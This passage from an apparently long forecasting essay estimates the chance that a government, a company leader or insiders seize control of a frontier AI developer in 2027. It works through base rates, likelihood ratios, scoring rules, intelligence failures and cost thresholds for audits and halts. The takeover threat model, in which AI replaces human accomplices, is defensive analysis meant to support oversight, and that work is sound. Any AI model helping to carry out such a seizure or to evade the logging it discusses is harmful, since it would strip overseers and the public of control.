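| Assumes independence | 27 | 27 to 499 | 5.1% |

The same three facts can therefore support 1% or 5%. Heavy overlap is the better assumption here, since one man's attitude to his office could explain all three. Something closer to full multiplication is appropriate when signs have separate causes, as a president's defiance of a court and the unexplained resignation of a lab's directors would, unless the president pressured the directors to resign.

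### The same forecast from steps

Each percentage in the next table assumes that the earlier steps on the same route have happened.

| Route | Illustrative steps | Chance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Tries to take over a developer's AI work: 10%. The company loses control: 30%. The takers keep control for seven days: 80%. A court or the resolution council finds that they lacked authority: 30% | 0.72% |
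| Company leader | AI can replace accomplices: 15%. A leader decides to use it to take control: 3%. The plan works and nobody notices: 30% | 0.14% |
| Faction in the state, or a small group of insiders | One rough guess for both | 0.05% |
| Total | | 0.9% |

The events of 2026 inform some of these estimates. The administration threatened Anthropic and restricted its models but never tried to run the company, so an attempt within a year should get a low probability. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, though other companies accepted theirs. The courts took weeks to intervene, so whoever seized a company would probably keep control for seven days. The chance of a finding against them is set low to account for companies that would rather make a deal than sue.

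The total of 0.9% is close to the 1.0% from the base rate and overlapping signs. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because anyone who has just calculated 1% will tend to choose steps that give a similar number. Two people should each work on one method separately and compare their answers only at the end. If the answers differ by a factor of ten, it is most useful to find the assumption responsible, since an average would hide it.

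The two methods also cover slightly different events, because the base rate leaves out the company route. Without that route, the steps add up to 0.8%. The 0.14% for the company route doesn't account for the chance that nobody discovers the plot. If investigators had a 30% chance of uncovering it in time, the route would add only 0.04 percentage points to the chance that the question settles as yes.

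### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows where better evidence would help. The first two rows below start from the 1.0% base-rate forecast, and the others start from the 0.9% forecast from steps.

| Input | Low and high values | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly base rate | 0.05% to 2% | 0.25% to 9.3% |
| Joint ratio of the signs | 2 to 27 | 0.4% to 5.1% |
| Chance that the government attempts a takeover | 3% to 30% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
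| Chance of a finding that the takers lacked authority | 10% to 80% | 0.4% to 2.1% |
| Chance that a company leader decides to take control | 0.5% to 15% | 0.8% to 1.4% |

The base rate moves the forecast most, by a factor of 37, so choosing the reference class is a better use of time than looking for another sign. Overlap between the signs has the second-largest effect. The company leader's decision matters little in 2027 because AI probably can't replace accomplices yet. If it were certain that AI could, the probability of a seizure through the company route alone would rise to 0.9%.

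A reasonable range for 2027 is 0.3% to 3%. It excludes the 9.3% figure, because the top of the base-rate range rests on the steel case alone, and the 5.1% figure, which requires independent signs. The range is a judgement about which inputs are defensible, not a statistical confidence interval.

When a decision needs a single probability, the right one is the average of the plausible estimates, weighted by how plausible each is. For example, equal weights on 0.3%, 1% and 3% give 1.4%. This is higher than the middle estimate because 3% is further above 1% than 0.3% is below it.

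A forecaster needs separate inputs for 2028 and 2029 to cover all three years of the model question for these four companies. Today's signs are weaker evidence about 2029 than about 2027, but AI will probably be able to replace more accomplices by then. With base rates of 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5% and joint ratios of 5, 3 and 2, the yearly chances are 1.0%, 0.9% and 1.0%. The chance of at least one seizure is then just under 3%, with a range of roughly 1% to 9%. Davidson's 10% over 30 years averages about 1% for each three-year period, but he was estimating the chance of taking over a country, which is harder than seizing AI development.

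### How one new event should change the forecast

A dramatic event can move a forecast too far. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed prediction markets after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The market probability that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. In odds, it fell from 9 to 1 to about 3 to 1, then rose to about 5 to 1. Traders at first treated the news as almost three times as likely if Anthropic was going to miss that valuation as if it was going to reach it, but within days they lowered that ratio to less than two.

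The announcement sounded as though it could cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres it relies on. But according to Astral Codex Ten, lawyers mostly read it much more narrowly. Forecasters should therefore work out which step an event affects before changing their forecasts.

Forecasters can plan how to update on the Super Intelligence Force's report before it comes out, which is due to happen in early February 2027. Suppose the report has a 60% chance of saying that the government already has broad powers over AI companies if the administration is going to attempt a takeover that year, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Such a claim would have a likelihood ratio of 2, raising the chance of an attempt from 10% to 18% and the whole forecast from 0.9% to 1.5%. If the claim also lowered the chance of courts ruling against those behind the takeover from 30% to 25%, the forecast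 would rise only to 1.3%.

A report that made no such claim should lower the forecast. Its ratio would be 40% divided by 70%, or about 0.57, which would cut the chance of an attempt to 6% and the forecast to 0.6%. Forecasters who plan to raise their estimate after a report that makes the claim, but leave it alone after one that doesn't, already expect it to rise on average, so they should raise it now instead.

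An actual attempt would raise the forecast far more. If the administration ordered officials to take over a developer's training runs, the probability of the first step would rise from 10% to 100% and the forecast would rise to about 7%, the same effect as a sign with a likelihood ratio of nearly 9. If the company then gave in, the forecast would rise to about 24%. After that, the forecast would depend mainly on whether a court would find the takeover unlawful, so a lawyer's opinion would be more informative than any further political sign.

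## Judging the forecasts and deciding when to act on a warning

If three forecasters put the chance of a seizure in 2027 at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the year will probably end without one, which will give little evidence about which forecast was right. Boards, auditors and officials have to decide how to respond to the danger long before anyone can check the forecasts.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe.

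| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Minus infinity |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.94 | −0.03 | −3.5 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.3 |

The two rules differ most for forecasts near zero. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true chance of 10%. The 0% forecast gets the better average Brier score (0.1 against 0.1125), even though it rules the event out. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that for any event with a true chance below 50%, a forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than any forecast more than double the true chance. Forecasts of a seizure could easily be more than double the true chance, so Brier scores would often favour people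 who dismissed the risk entirely.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for forecasts of extreme risks. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

Contest organisers should also avoid making forecasters bet against one another for a shared pot. Serafini and colleagues studied one such scheme that seismologists had used, and found that with three or more players it rewards disagreeing with the crowd. If the other forecasts are too high on average, a player can expect to gain by forecasting below the true probability.

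### How little one event can prove

Suppose one forecaster gives a seizure a 3% chance each year, another gives it 1%, and the first is right. A year with a seizure multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 3 (3% divided by 1%). A quiet year multiplies them by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, which slightly favours the second. Because the odds multiply, their logarithms add, and the average gain per year is

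0.03 × ln(3) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 228 independent forecast-years (ln 20 ≈ 3.00, divided by 0.0132), during which we would expect about seven seizures. Four companies would supply 228 company-years in 57 calendar years, but those company-years would not be independent, since one president could threaten all four companies.

A single seizure would favour a 3% forecast over a 1% forecast by only 3 to 1, but over a 0.01% forecast by 300 to 1. It could therefore discredit someone who had treated the danger as negligible.

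Earthquake forecasters have far more data and still have trouble telling which of two forecasts is better. Serafini and colleagues worked through an example with 10,000 places, where one forecast gives each place a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. The data favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 places have earthquakes, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. Even if the higher forecast were exactly right, more than 12 places would have earthquakes only about a fifth of the time.

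Coup forecasters can partly test low-probability forecasts by judging many countries together. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, point out that ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce about one attempt in total. They expected about five attempts worldwide in 2017 but thought this was probably too high, because their models relied on decades when coups were more common. If five had been the right expectation, the chance of seeing one attempt or none that year would have been only about 4%. Forecasts about AI companies can't be tested this way because no comparable group of companies exists.

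### What can be scored instead

Forecasts about the lower rungs of the ladder of outcomes can be tested sooner. Suppose the chance of compelled access to a company's models is 30% each year and a rival forecaster says 10%. By the same calculation, telling the two forecasts apart takes about 20 forecast-years instead of 228. Evaluators can also score forecasts of intermediate steps, such as whether a company that receives an unlawful order sues within 30 days and whether the government obeys the first ruling.

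Forecasters can also predict the warning signs themselves. For example, the earlier figures for the Super Intelligence Force's report imply a 33% chance that the report will claim broad existing powers (10% × 60% + 90% × 30%). The forecast's Brier score will be 0.45 if the report makes that claim and 0.11 if it doesn't. A forecaster who often scores badly on such questions probably misunderstands how the administration behaves.

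The questions should be relevant as well as easy to settle. Karger and colleagues suggest using groups of early signs that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another, which also reduces overlap in the evidence. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk, and measured how much each answer would change people's estimates of the probability of human extinction. Metaculus later published four of the most informative questions, each paired with the extinction question. Researchers could do the same for seizures, for example by asking forecasters how likely a seizure is if a president openly defies a final court order, and how likely it is if no president does.

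Choosing good forecasting questions may not reduce disagreement before those questions resolve. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 people, in which one group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the other gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other's view during the study.

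Good short-term scores are also limited evidence about long-term forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* examined the first 38 questions to resolve from a tournament held in 2022. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who claims skill at forecasting seizures should at least beat that rule on the lower rungs.

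Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that take decades to settle. They would split highly accurate forecasters into two teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast. This gives the teams feedback within days and a reason to think carefully. But teams that make the same mistake can still score perfectly.

### How these forecasts go wrong

Plotters hide what they are doing, so forecasters have to interpret a lack of evidence, and intelligence agencies have got this wrong in both directions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts took the lack of evidence of banned weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. In August 1978, the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation, and the shah fled five months later. Robert Jervis, who reviewed that failure for the CIA, found that analysts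 expected the shah to crack down if the unrest became serious, so they took his restraint as a sign that it wasn't. Someone who assumes that a board or court would already have acted if a lab were in danger is making the same mistake. People who make either mistake usually can't name anything that would change their minds, so forecasters should write down in advance what they would expect to see if there were a plot and if there weren't.

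If a warning leads to precautions that prevent the event, it can also look like a false alarm, and people may ignore the next one. This may have happened in Israel in 1973. That spring, Israel received warnings of an Egyptian attack and put its army on alert at considerable expense. No attack came, which seemed to vindicate the head of military intelligence, who had thought war unlikely. His directorate still rated the probability of war as low on 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked. Historians disagree about why Egypt waited, and the alert may have had nothing to do with it. A run of forecasts that seem too high while precautions are increasing is a sign of this problem. Forecasters can guard against it by publishing two probabilities, one if nobody acts and one if a named measure is taken, though only the one whose condition is met can be tested.

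An accusation can instead bring on the move it predicts. On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, a Turkish officer told the intelligence service about a plot. The plotters reportedly realised they had been discovered and began that evening rather than at three in the morning. The warning probably helped the government, because millions of people were still awake to hear the president's call to resist. In a company, a chief executive who learns that the directors suspect him could delete records or rush a training run, so the directors should secure copies of the logs before they confront him. A move that comes within days of a leak or a hearing suggests that the warning affected the timing, but not that the warning created the intention.

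Forecasters may also see their political opponents as the threat. From 1981, Soviet intelligence told its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack. Because Moscow had asked for alarming details, some officers reported them without believing them. A forecaster shows political bias when their estimate jumps after a change of president and they can't point to anything the new president has done to justify it. Forecasters can test for this by describing the conduct without names and asking whether they would give the same estimate for a leader of the other party. A biased source can still be right. In 2024, a South Korean opposition politician correctly warned of martial law.

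Rapid AI progress shortens the time between a warning and the event. In the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute analysed, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. People this surprised by what AI can do will also be surprised by how soon a plotter can manage without accomplices. Suppose a board needs four months to arrange a full audit, and AI goes from assisting researchers to replacing them in six months. The board then has two months to notice the change and order the audit. A yearly review would probably miss that window, so forecasters should update their forecasts whenever a company reports a large jump in the share of research that AI does.

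### When a measure is worth its cost

Someone deciding whether to act doesn't need to know whether a seizure is likely. The rule is to take a measure when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Here *p* is the probability of a seizure without the measure, *C* is the cost of the measure, and *L* is the loss it would avert, on average, if a seizure would otherwise happen. If a seizure would do $500 billion of damage and the measure would prevent one seizure in five, *L* is $100 billion. The costs and effects below are invented.

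| Measure | Cost | Seizures prevented | Loss averted | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More logging and audits at four companies for a year | $50 million | 1 in 5 | $100 billion | 0.05% |
| Two-week halt at one company | $2 billion | 1 in 5 | $100 billion | 2% |
| One-year halt at one company | $50 billion | 4 in 5 | $400 billion | 12.5% |

Logging and audits mainly protect against people inside a company. The earlier illustrative forecast gave a 0.14% chance that a company leader would seize control at one of the four companies in 2027, nearly three times the 0.05% threshold. Nobody will ever verify that figure, because establishing by odds of 20 to 1 that the true chance was 0.14% rather than 0.05% would take more than 5,000 forecast-years.

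The measure can still be worth taking, because wrongly failing to act could lose far more than wrongly acting. If the true chance is only 0.01%, the companies spend $50 million for an expected benefit of $10 million, a net loss of $40 million. If it is 1%, the expected benefit is $1 billion, and failing to act forgoes a net gain of $950 million. If the two chances are equally plausible, their average is about 0.5%, ten times the threshold.

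This reasoning can be abused, because anyone can justify almost any cheap precaution by imagining a large enough loss, and a hundred of them together would be expensive. Proponents should therefore have to show that a measure works, for instance by having a team try to evade the new logs. If the measure would prevent only one seizure in 500, the threshold rises to 5% and the measure is no longer justified.

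Halting a project requires much stronger evidence. The overall forecast of 0.9% for 2027 is well below the threshold for even a two-week halt. In the earlier example, an order to take over a developer's training runs raised the forecast to about 7%, enough for the two-week halt, and the company's surrender raised it to about 24%, enough for the long one. Those forecasts count a seizure only if a later finding shows that the takers lacked authority. The rule should use the probability of an unlawful seizure, proven or not, which might reach the thresholds sooner.

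Much of the disagreement about halting a project is about the size of the loss. Someone who thinks a seizure would lead to a lasting dictatorship might put the damage at $5 trillion, which would lower the probability of seizure needed to justify a one-year halt to 1.25%. Others will reply that lost revenue isn't the only harm from a halt, since a less careful rival might pull ahead. A government with the power to halt a lab could also use that power to coerce it, in which case the halt might make a seizure more likely.

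Karger and colleagues consider whether forecasters should deliberately exaggerate extreme risks, because underestimating them does more harm than overestimating them. They advise against it, since the forecaster and the official might then each add a safety margin. Forecasters should report what they believe, and decision-makers should then weigh the harm from each kind of mistake. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should teach them about small probabilities rather than inflate the forecast.

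### Who should warn whom

No single organisation should be the only source of warnings. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, an Israeli commission of inquiry recommended strengthening other bodies that could challenge military intelligence. An agency whose director might be a plotter can't be the only one watching for plots, and neither can a company's security team. Independent forecasters with published accuracy scores would be better placed to issue general warnings. Employees and auditors are more likely to have specific evidence, but they need legal protection to report it.

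A warning should state a probability and a period. In 1951, American intelligence called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later found that his colleagues had understood this to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Numerical probabilities were still the exception when *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* described a US intelligence research agency's 2011–2015 forecasting tournaments. Readers can misunderstand numbers too. Predictive Heuristics gave a coup attempt in Thailand an 11% chance in 2017. The Thai defence ministry dismissed an attempt as unlikely, although an 11% chance already means that it is unlikely.

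A warning should go to at least two recipients who can act independently of each other, because one may dismiss it. In June 1991, the mayor of Moscow secretly told the American ambassador that senior officials were plotting against Mikhail Gorbachev, and named several of them. The Americans told Gorbachev, who dismissed the warning. Two months later, those officials were among the leaders of a coup against him. For a suspected plot by a chief executive, the recipients could be the directors who don't work for the company and the state attorney general who enforces its commitments. For a suspected move by a president, they could be the company's lawyers and senior legislators from both parties. In China, a warning about a faction might reach only officials who belong to it, or give the leadership an excuse for a purge.

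General forecasts should normally be public so anyone can score them. Specific accusations should usually begin in private, because they may be false and because publicity could lead plotters to destroy evidence. A private warning needs a deadline. If the authority that received it has done nothing by then, the sender should take it to another.

Decision-makers should agree on thresholds before they know whom a warning will concern. If a forecast above 2% automatically halts a project, a forecaster who opposes halts may be tempted to report 1.9%. Thresholds are safer if they combine the probability with events that outsiders can check. For example, a company could commit to an independent audit within 14 days if its chief executive obtained unlogged access to a model, and to a two-week halt if the board could not establish what the executive did with that access. Legislators could agree to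 hold a hearing within a week if a president refused to obey a final court order about an AI company.

Each measure should also have an end date, so that an emergency power doesn't become permanent. People who agree to act when the probability of a seizure is 2% must expect that, 49 times out of 50, no seizure would have happened even if they had done nothing. They should announce this at the start, because after three or four warnings with no seizure, there will be strong pressure to ignore the next one.
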